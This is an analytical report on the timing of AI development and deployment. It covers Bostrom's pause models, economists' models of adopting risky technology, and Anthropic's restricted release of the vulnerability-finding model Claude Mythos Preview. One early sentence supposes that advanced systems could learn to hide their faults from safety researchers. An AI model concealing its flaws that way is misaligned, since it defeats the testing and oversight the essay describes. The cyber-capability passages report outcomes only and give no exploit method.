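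In one scenario AGI is available immediately, and safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. With all the earlier refinements included, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

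In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. If the starting risk was 50 per cent and people could choose when to build AGI, their best plan would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Taking the full five years to build it and then pausing for 1.3 years would lower the risk to 20 per cent, but in his model the five years are worth more than the six-point reduction in risk.

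The case for hurrying depends on Bostrom's assumption about the size of the early burst of safety progress. It would be weaker if advanced systems were harder to study than today's or learned to hide their faults. The case for a late pause is more robust, because researchers can usually learn more about a system they have than about one that hasn't been built.

Safety tests during the pause would help people decide when to end it. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe fails a given test 30 per cent of the time, and people launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. People would lose this gain, a form of option value, if they fixed the launch date in advance.

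The best length of pause also depends on conditions during it. If near-AGI systems helped people build new weapons or start wars, each month of waiting would be more dangerous. If medicine advanced enough without superintelligence, waiting would do much less harm. Suppose death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old when the pause began. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, so his calculation leaves out a strong reason for patience. He has acknowledged in discussion that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

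A badly designed pause could also do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later. One with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent.

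For these reasons Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to slow down alone and use its lead for safety work. Such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause that long would require rivals to cooperate or governments to intervene, which he considers riskier.

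### Future generations and the harm to the living

The model counts the end of humanity as about eight billion early deaths and nothing more. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, criticises this in *Full speed ahead!*. Like many people, he cares about future generations, and the model gives that concern no weight. It therefore leaves out part of what living people want, as well as the interests of people not yet born.

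In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth analysing by itself. The paper does discuss love of family. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, but Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

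Even a modest concern for future people could justify a longer delay. In the simplest version of the 50 per cent example, if people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then fall from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Defenders of the paper point to falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about the living. Critics reply that governments plan centuries ahead when they make rules for nuclear waste. The evidence is compatible with a middle position, since people can care less about future generations than about their own families and still think it would be terrible if there were no future generations.

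Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues from the other direction. He says a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including the parents and friends of those who call for it, by delaying medical progress. He also objects that if every possible future person counts, the number is so large that everyone alive today hardly matters, and he rejects any ethics with that result. The 2003 calculation is open to this objection, because it would let countless generations die of curable diseases to lower existential risk by one percentage point. (Whether someone who slows AI down kills these people or only fails to save them is a separate dispute.)

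Barnett concedes that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. At a risk of 1 per cent, almost all of Bostrom's tables support an immediate launch. At 20 per cent, they often support waiting for months or years if safety work makes good progress. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and the model can't be used to resolve it because the level of risk is one of its inputs.

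### Whether the launch date would ever arrive

Another objection is that following the model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose it gives a delay of three years. A year later, the people then alive would still have about 40 years left to live on average, so running the model again might give another three-year delay, and so on.

Under the formula, the launch date stays the same as long as safety work progresses as expected. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to a fixed threshold, and each year of work brings the risk closer to that threshold. In the 50 per cent example, the risk after one year is 45 per cent and the remaining delay is 8.4 years, exactly one year less than at the start. The launch would be postponed repeatedly only if people kept expecting progress that never came, or kept raising their estimate of the risk.

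People may still postpone a launch for reasons outside the formula. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who intends to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they might prefer to wait for decades, and their successors might do the same. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but worries more about cases where one company or an international body controls the decision.

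### Who would get the longer lives

The calculation assumes that everyone gets the extra years. If only one person in ten got them and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77 per cent. But the other nine in ten would face a risk of death from the launch and gain no years. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the break-even risk would be 25 per cent.

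Unequal access would also undermine the argument that priority for the worst off favors an early launch, because sick and poor people have the most to gain only if the treatments reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he sets such questions aside. Those questions are central to the anti-incumbent argument, because a company that controlled the first superintelligence could have more power over everyone else than any existing incumbent has.

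Some critics add that death is not the worst possible outcome. If a few people used superintelligence to dominate everyone else, a long life under their rule might be worse than death. The model does not include this outcome, and adding it would lower the risk worth taking.

### Who may take the gamble

Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. He considers unanimous consent too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in 2030. He cites no survey, but if he is right, people are far more cautious than Bostrom assumes in his formula for the value of extra years.

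Häggström is less fair when he says that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk. Such a case appears in the simplest timing model, but only if safety work makes no progress. Once Bostrom adds a 3 per cent discount rate, the answer for the same case is never to launch.

Bostrom has answered a similar complaint about consent. He argues that a researcher can calculate what a launch would do for people without saying who should choose, just as a surgeon can explain the risks of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. He also doubts that the real decision will come from the most legitimate process possible, so he thinks it useful to ask which decision people should push for.

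That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse an operation and risk only his or her own life, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch. The people a launch endangered would disagree about the right date even if they all accepted the model.

Bostrom's definition of risk raises a further problem, because the risk can also stand for the expected share of people killed. Under the break-even formula, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. One critic observed that almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, and that the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that his simplest model leaves out fairness, and that killing people by lottery may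 be morally different from letting a technology develop. That distinction is plausible when no one person causes the outcome, but weaker for a company that knows the risk and decides to launch.

Such a company might well decide when to launch. If the leading developer pauses by itself, as Bostrom prefers, its managers choose when the pause ends. A competitor catching up gives them a commercial reason to end it early, and people outside the company have no vote.

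## Economists' models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that affects everyone at once. Most technologies spread from one industry to another over years, and people learn about the dangers along the way. Several economists have modelled this process since 2023. They start from similar premises: AI raises output, and nobody knows yet whether it will turn out to be harmful. Yet some conclude that society should adopt AI slowly and others that it should hurry. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether people can then stop using AI.

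### The case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will eventually expose it, and the industries using it will suffer damage unless they switch back. Some industries won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

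In the paper's numerical example, the new technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of carrying a hidden danger. If it does, it takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and half of the industries using it would be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely, so the industries that would do the least damage should adopt first and the others should follow as confidence grows. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows the best adoption path if no disaster occurs, at two possible rates of improvement for the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year.

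| Years without a disaster | Chance of a hidden danger | Industries that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

After the first few decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, reaching full adoption in almost 60 years instead of about 40. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. A better tool for spreading disinformation, for example, does more harm. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year is equivalent to losing $71 today, but if it grows by 3.8 per cent a year, it is equivalent to losing $500. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in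 the future, so adopting it a few years late loses only a small share of them.

Some of this caution comes from the model's assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so industries gain little from adopting it early. The damage also grows forever, at the same rate as the technology improves, and nobody finds a remedy. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

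Their explanation of why private firms move too fast depends less on these details. A firm gets the profits from a new technology but bears only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a firm's own loss is the square root of society's loss, so a firm expects to lose only 2 units when society would lose 4. About 92 per cent of industries would then have adopted the slower-growing technology after 30 years, when the best share at that point is 29 per cent.

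Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A separate tax for each industry would correct both the speed and order of adoption, but a government would need very detailed information to set it. A single tax on all industries can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and allowing it in the others.

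### When people learn only by using AI

In that model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where harm is discovered only through use, so that delay postpones the discovery as well as the benefits.

A two-period example shows what difference this makes. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful, in which case using it everywhere also does damage of 4 per period, so the average gain is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. Using AI everywhere in the first period shows for certain whether it is harmful.

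| | Use AI everywhere now | Wait, while tests reveal any harm | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop using AI | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| People cannot stop | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Using AI immediately brings 0.2 in the first period. If people can stop, they continue in the second period only if AI proved harmless, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they can't stop, the second period adds only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If they wait instead, and testing would reveal any harm, they lose the first 0.2 but still get the 0.72.

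So if tests can reveal the harm, reversibility decides the matter: people should use AI now if they can stop later, and wait if they can't. If only use reveals the harm, complete delay is a mistake in both rows. People who can't stop do best with a compromise. Suppose, as Gans does, that a harmful system has a 50 per cent chance of being found out if half of the economy uses it, and so on in proportion. The best plan is then to use AI in about 69 per cent of the economy, which is worth 0.43. (These results come from the paper's payoff functions. Two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips.)

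The example also gives option value an exact size. Let b be the benefit, d the damage, p the chance of harm and w the weight on the second period. Then

option value = w × p × (d − b)

which here is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54. It is the chance of discovering harm, multiplied by the net loss that people then avoid. Waiting costs b − p × d = 0.2, the average gain from the first period. If AI is irreversible, people should wait, because 0.54 is more than 0.2. If AI is reversible, people who use it now keep the whole 0.54 anyway, so they gain nothing by waiting.

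The option value is proportional to the share of harmful systems that tests catch. For an irreversible technology, waiting is still better than using it everywhere if tests catch at least 37 per cent of them. The option value is higher when harm is less likely but more severe. A 10 per cent chance of damage of 8 has the same average damage as a 20 per cent chance of damage of 4, but the option value rises to 0.63. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* proves a similar result for a firm that doesn't know how good future AI will be. More uncertainty around the same average raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of deploying today unchanged.

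Learning can justify using AI even when the first period brings an expected loss. If the chance of harm were 30 per cent, using AI everywhere would lose 0.2 on average in the first period. But if people could stop using it, they would gain 0.63 on average in the second, so trying it would be worthwhile. Above a chance of harm of about 39 per cent, it would not be.

The weak point in the argument for speed is its assumption that people learn in proportion to how widely they use AI. Health services across Europe learned a great deal from the Swedish mammography trial, which screened only some 53,000 women with AI. Suppose a trial covering 5 per cent of the economy were certain to reveal any harm. If the technology were irreversible, running the trial first would be worth 0.70, nearly twice as much as using AI everywhere at once. Gans's argument is stronger for harms that appear only in wide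 use. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a laboratory but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

Preparation can replace delay. If better computer security or help for displaced workers halved the damage to 2, immediate use would be worth 1.14 even if it were irreversible, compared with 0.72 for waiting.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

In these examples society survives the harm and can act on what it has learned. The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead considers human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises living standards by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 6 per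 cent of a year's consumption (1 per cent of six years' worth) and a gain of 10 per cent. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected loss would be 12 per cent, more than the gain, and people should stop using AI immediately.

If AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, people in this model should keep using it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The best plan is to use AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When risk aversion is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent risk.

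In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk when people adopt AI, and adds the possibility that AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption at once, same lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
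| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, while longer lives with ordinary fast growth would justify 29 per cent. This is because extra purchases become less valuable as people buy more, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Such high risks are acceptable in Bostrom's lifespan model for the same reason.

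Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the largest acceptable risk of extinction. If consumption becomes infinite and risk aversion is 2, a much lower discount rate reduces that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lifespans double, the lower discount rate instead raises it from 30 to 91 per cent. Much of that rise comes from population growth, since the birth rate stays constant while people die less often. Anyone who thinks that adding people has no value in itself can reject that part of the rise.

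The answer also differs between people. A poor person gains much more from extra consumption than a rich person does, and so has more reason to accept the risk. Neither model includes safety research, although Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until researchers have made it less dangerous.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

In Jones's models, people who stop using AI are safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question that assumption because some existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are dangerous. Suppose the world faces a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year until scientists have made 50 more years' worth of progress, after which it is safe. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 39 per cent, or 22 per cent if progress is twice as fast. If progress stopped for good, a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

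The danger may instead come from progress itself. Suppose scientists make 50 discoveries, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe regardless of when they make it. The total risk is again 39 per cent, however fast the discoveries come. Slowing down would help only if discoveries were more dangerous when they came close together, for instance because researchers had less time to study each one. Stopping altogether would avoid the risks of the remaining discoveries.

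Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as the world develops, as some kinds of pollution have. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

This is a good argument against halting all technology but a weaker one for hurrying AI, because it applies when every technology speeds up together. Advancing AI while vaccines and computer security develop at their old pace could raise the total risk. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero if dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures keep to a fixed schedule. The argument also relies on governments spending sensible amounts on safety as countries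 get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is one of the ways growth reduces risk.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know whether people will learn more about a technology by using it or by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand a technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop expanding if it ran the technology itself, and changes the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses how far to expand and pays no penalty.

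A regulator might, for example, allow an AI tutor in 100 schools in the first year. If the results were good, it could allow 1,000 schools in the second year, and if they were bad, it could keep the number at 100. The regulator would learn both from the schools' use of the tutor and from waiting a year, because some effects on children take time to appear.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well under this rule as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company privately knows. They assume the company is keener to expand than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or captures more of the gain. So if even this company stays below the cap, it probably has private information that justifies caution, or expects to get some soon, and society benefits from its caution too. Among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also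 the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. That makes it credible, because a company can't hope to get different terms by stalling.

The guarantee depends on how good the regulator's information is. If the regulator has no staff to study the schools, it has to guess at the cap, and the proof shows only that society does no worse than if the regulator had acted on that guess. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out the pressure to release something before a rival does.

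### Rivals that release too early

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study that pressure in *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it first. Releasing early gives a company a lasting advantage, because it can collect users' data and customers find it troublesome to switch.

An example with invented figures shows how the model works. The two systems share a design, so either both are safe or both are dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance that they are dangerous. In each of two periods, a safe product earns $100 million across the whole market. A dangerous product causes an accident on release, for which the companies must pay $450 million. Perfect tests during the first period would reveal the danger in time. If only one company releases early and its system is safe, it keeps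 75 per cent of the market in the second period. The table gives one company's expected profit over both periods.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | $40 million | $20 million |
| Company releases early | $50 million | $35 million |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $35 million each, although they would have earned $40 million each if both had tested first. They also expose the public to a 20 per cent chance of an accident that the tests would have prevented. A company with no rival would have tested first, because it would have earned $80 million by doing so and $70 million by releasing early.

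Making companies pay for accidents doesn't by itself stop them from releasing too early. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability at which a single company would choose what is best for society. It is less than the full harm, because a company also doesn't capture the full benefit of a safe product. If an accident cost society $900 million and consumers gained as much from a safe product as the companies did, the right liability would be the $450 million used in the example. The two rivals still release too early at that amount.

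A smaller first-mover advantage encourages testing. If the early company kept 60 per cent of the market instead of 75, each company would test first if it expected its rival to do the same, but would rush if it expected its rival to rush. When both rush for this reason, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by fear of missing out. At 55 per cent, both would test first whatever they expected.

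Competition can also make companies too slow. If their tests are poor, each may wait for its rival to take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. For a given first-mover advantage, companies release too early when the danger is fairly unlikely and too late when it is more likely. When it is even more likely, no company releases early, which would also maximise their joint profit.

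These results contradict the claim that more competition is always the remedy for the power of incumbents, here the leading AI companies. A new rival may reduce their market power but also make every company release products too soon. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the development of human-level AI. In its model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Mergers or a cautious public developer can therefore make society better off in some circumstances.

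A monopolist that pays for too little of the harm it causes will also release too early, so that isn't a general defence of monopoly. The Toulouse model leaves out price competition and the political power that a dominant company might gain. Its results favour some kinds of competition over others. Rules that let customers switch suppliers easily would weaken the incumbents and reduce the reward for rushing. A challenger that copied the incumbents' models would add to the race without adding variety, but one with a different design would be less likely to share their faults.

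### Which inputs anyone has measured

Jones bases the value of a year of life on estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Economists have also estimated risk aversion, but not precisely enough for this purpose. Estimates of up to 2 are standard in macroeconomics, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and in Jones's first model, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 33 per cent to 4 per cent.

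The probabilities of disaster in these models are either opinions or made up. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median answer from a survey of AI experts, about a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. They took their growth rates from a consulting firm's forecast, and assumed the size of the damage and the share of industries unable to switch back. Jones describes his yearly risks of extinction as "completely made up". According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The Toulouse results are mostly general proofs and don't measure the size of the first-mover advantage.

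Whether adoption can be undone would be easier to study than the chance of extinction, and in the two-period example it can reverse the advice on how fast to adopt. Italy's block of ChatGPT offers a little evidence. OpenAI could withdraw the service quickly, but many Italians got around the block.

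## Claude Mythos Preview and the choice to withhold a model

Choi and colleagues model a race in which a company that waits loses customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic took that risk in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected organisations. The public got a comparable model nine weeks later.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same skill, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers to build similar models soon and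 wanted the people who maintain important software to have a head start.

They got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and nine technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and change.

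On 2 June, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and some biological questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

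In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Seven days later, it judged that its own safeguards were strong enough.

The US government seems to have had an advisory role. In its announcements, Anthropic describes consulting the government but not needing its permission. Anthropic was discussing the model's abilities with officials when it launched Glasswing, and it chose to expand the programme after several weeks of "close collaboration" with the government, its partners and others. It also said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government.

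### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners mostly searched their own products. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla, which also tested the model, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can't count most of the partners' repairs because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software quietly.

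Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to track because the company publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
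| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Not all of this progress is a benefit of withholding Mythos Preview, because other Claude models found some of the flaws, and defenders would have found many of the rest if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Withholding it helped only where defenders fixed a flaw before attackers had an equally good tool.

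The security company VulnCheck is much harsher. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Garrity also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew, and wonders whether the project was an overhyped marketing campaign.

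Garrity's 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws. KIberblick explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. It adds that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Comparing either number with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, since outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws it reported.

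Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. But Anthropic keeps a flaw's details secret until a deadline passes, so the low number could also mean that the disclosure process works.

The criticism about maintainers is stronger. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, must check each report, write a fix and release it. By May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

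Checking reports before sending them would spare maintainers this work, but Anthropic is short of human reviewers too. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. On 16 November, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cut the period before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The shorter deadlines may push large companies to fix flaws faster, but they give volunteers less time when some had already asked for more.

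### Who gets a substitute first

Commey compares how fast attackers and defenders can get a substitute for a withheld model. Let λS be the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute and λD the rate for ordinary defenders. If the rates are constant, the average wait is 1/λ. Restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders have when

λS > λD

Commey's baseline waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years correspond to rates of 0.95 and 0.70 per year, so the condition holds. The chance that the adversary finds a substitute first is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 per cent.

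Commey finds that immediate release would help the defender more, but this assumes that the AI model is equally useful to both sides. With the baseline rates and a one-year horizon, a release adds more to the adversary's abilities than to the defender's if the model is over 28 per cent more useful to the adversary.

Even when defenders gain more, an open release may not be the best policy. Commey scores four policies, counting misuse by casual wrongdoers and the permanence of published weights as drawbacks. The scores are in arbitrary units, and those closer to zero are better.

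| Policy | Score at the baseline |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open release with safeguards after 1.72 years | −1.07 |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.11 |
| Permanently restricted access | −1.46 |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 |

Even at rates that seem to favour release, giving selected defenders a head start comes out slightly ahead. The ranking depends on assumed inputs. Commey tried 2,048 other combinations, and each policy was best in some of them. Permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent, but that share ranged from 8 to 32 per cent depending on how widely the inputs could vary.

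Anthropic's choice falls between these policies. After the head start, it opened Fable 5 to the public but kept the weights on its own servers, so it can still monitor users and withdraw the model. This avoids much of the downside of an irreversible release, though people must still rely on Anthropic for access.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a September report for Anthropic, found that comparable models had arrived about five months after the launch of Glasswing, and that one of them was free to download. That is less than half the average time adversaries take to find a substitute in Commey's baseline. Commey's model also has attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a free download is available to both on the same day.

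A head start is useful only if defenders put protection in place before it ends. Commey gives the chance of this as

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection and τ is the length of the head start in years. The baseline μ is 2.5, an average of about five months. With a five-month head start, the chance is 55 per cent.

The open-source figures suggest slower progress. More than five months after 22 May, Anthropic knew of 629 fixes. Even if all of them were for flaws it had reported by that date, the known fixes would cover only 39 per cent of those flaws. At a constant rate, the average repair would then take about 11 months, and the chance of finishing one within the head start would fall to 31 per cent. Users must also install a repair before it protects them. Organisations with their own engineers can move faster,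 so much of the benefit probably went to them.

### The fairness of a head start

There are two sets of incumbents in this case. One is Anthropic itself. Commey notes that restricted access protects a developer's revenue, its customers' dependence on it and the data it collects, even if nobody becomes safer. A developer may therefore restrict a model more than is good for society. (Commey adds that selfish motives can also favour openness, for example when a company gives away a model to undercut a competitor's product.)

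The other incumbents are the large companies that got the model early, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A start-up competing with them could not use Mythos Preview unless Anthropic gave it access, and the start-up's customers may have had less protection as a result. A company that chooses who gets a powerful tool can affect competition in other markets even if it picks its partners purely for safety.

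Anthropic answers that the partners' software underlies almost everyone else's. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a dentist's office benefits without using the AI model. For most of the organisations added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also offered other organisations help with publicly available models. In three weeks, businesses using one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, through a security product repaired over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

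This is a good reason to start with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Starting there does less to protect organisations whose risks lie in their own systems, such as a hospital with custom-built software. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Some people without access accepted the restriction, including Simon Willison, an independent developer who called extra time for trusted teams reasonable because the security risks were credible.

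Help for open-source maintainers came later and was selective. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered them free scans by the company's strongest models from 8 October. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and new projects usually don't qualify. The most overworked maintainers therefore gain little from it. They need people to write fixes, yet in April Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in free use of the model as in donations to open-source groups.

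A fairer programme would publish its admission criteria, reserve places for small organisations and pay for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. It could also let someone other than the developer choose the recipients. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run such work.

### Who could check the decision

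Outsiders could confirm some of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint for each flaw in open-source software that it reports or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

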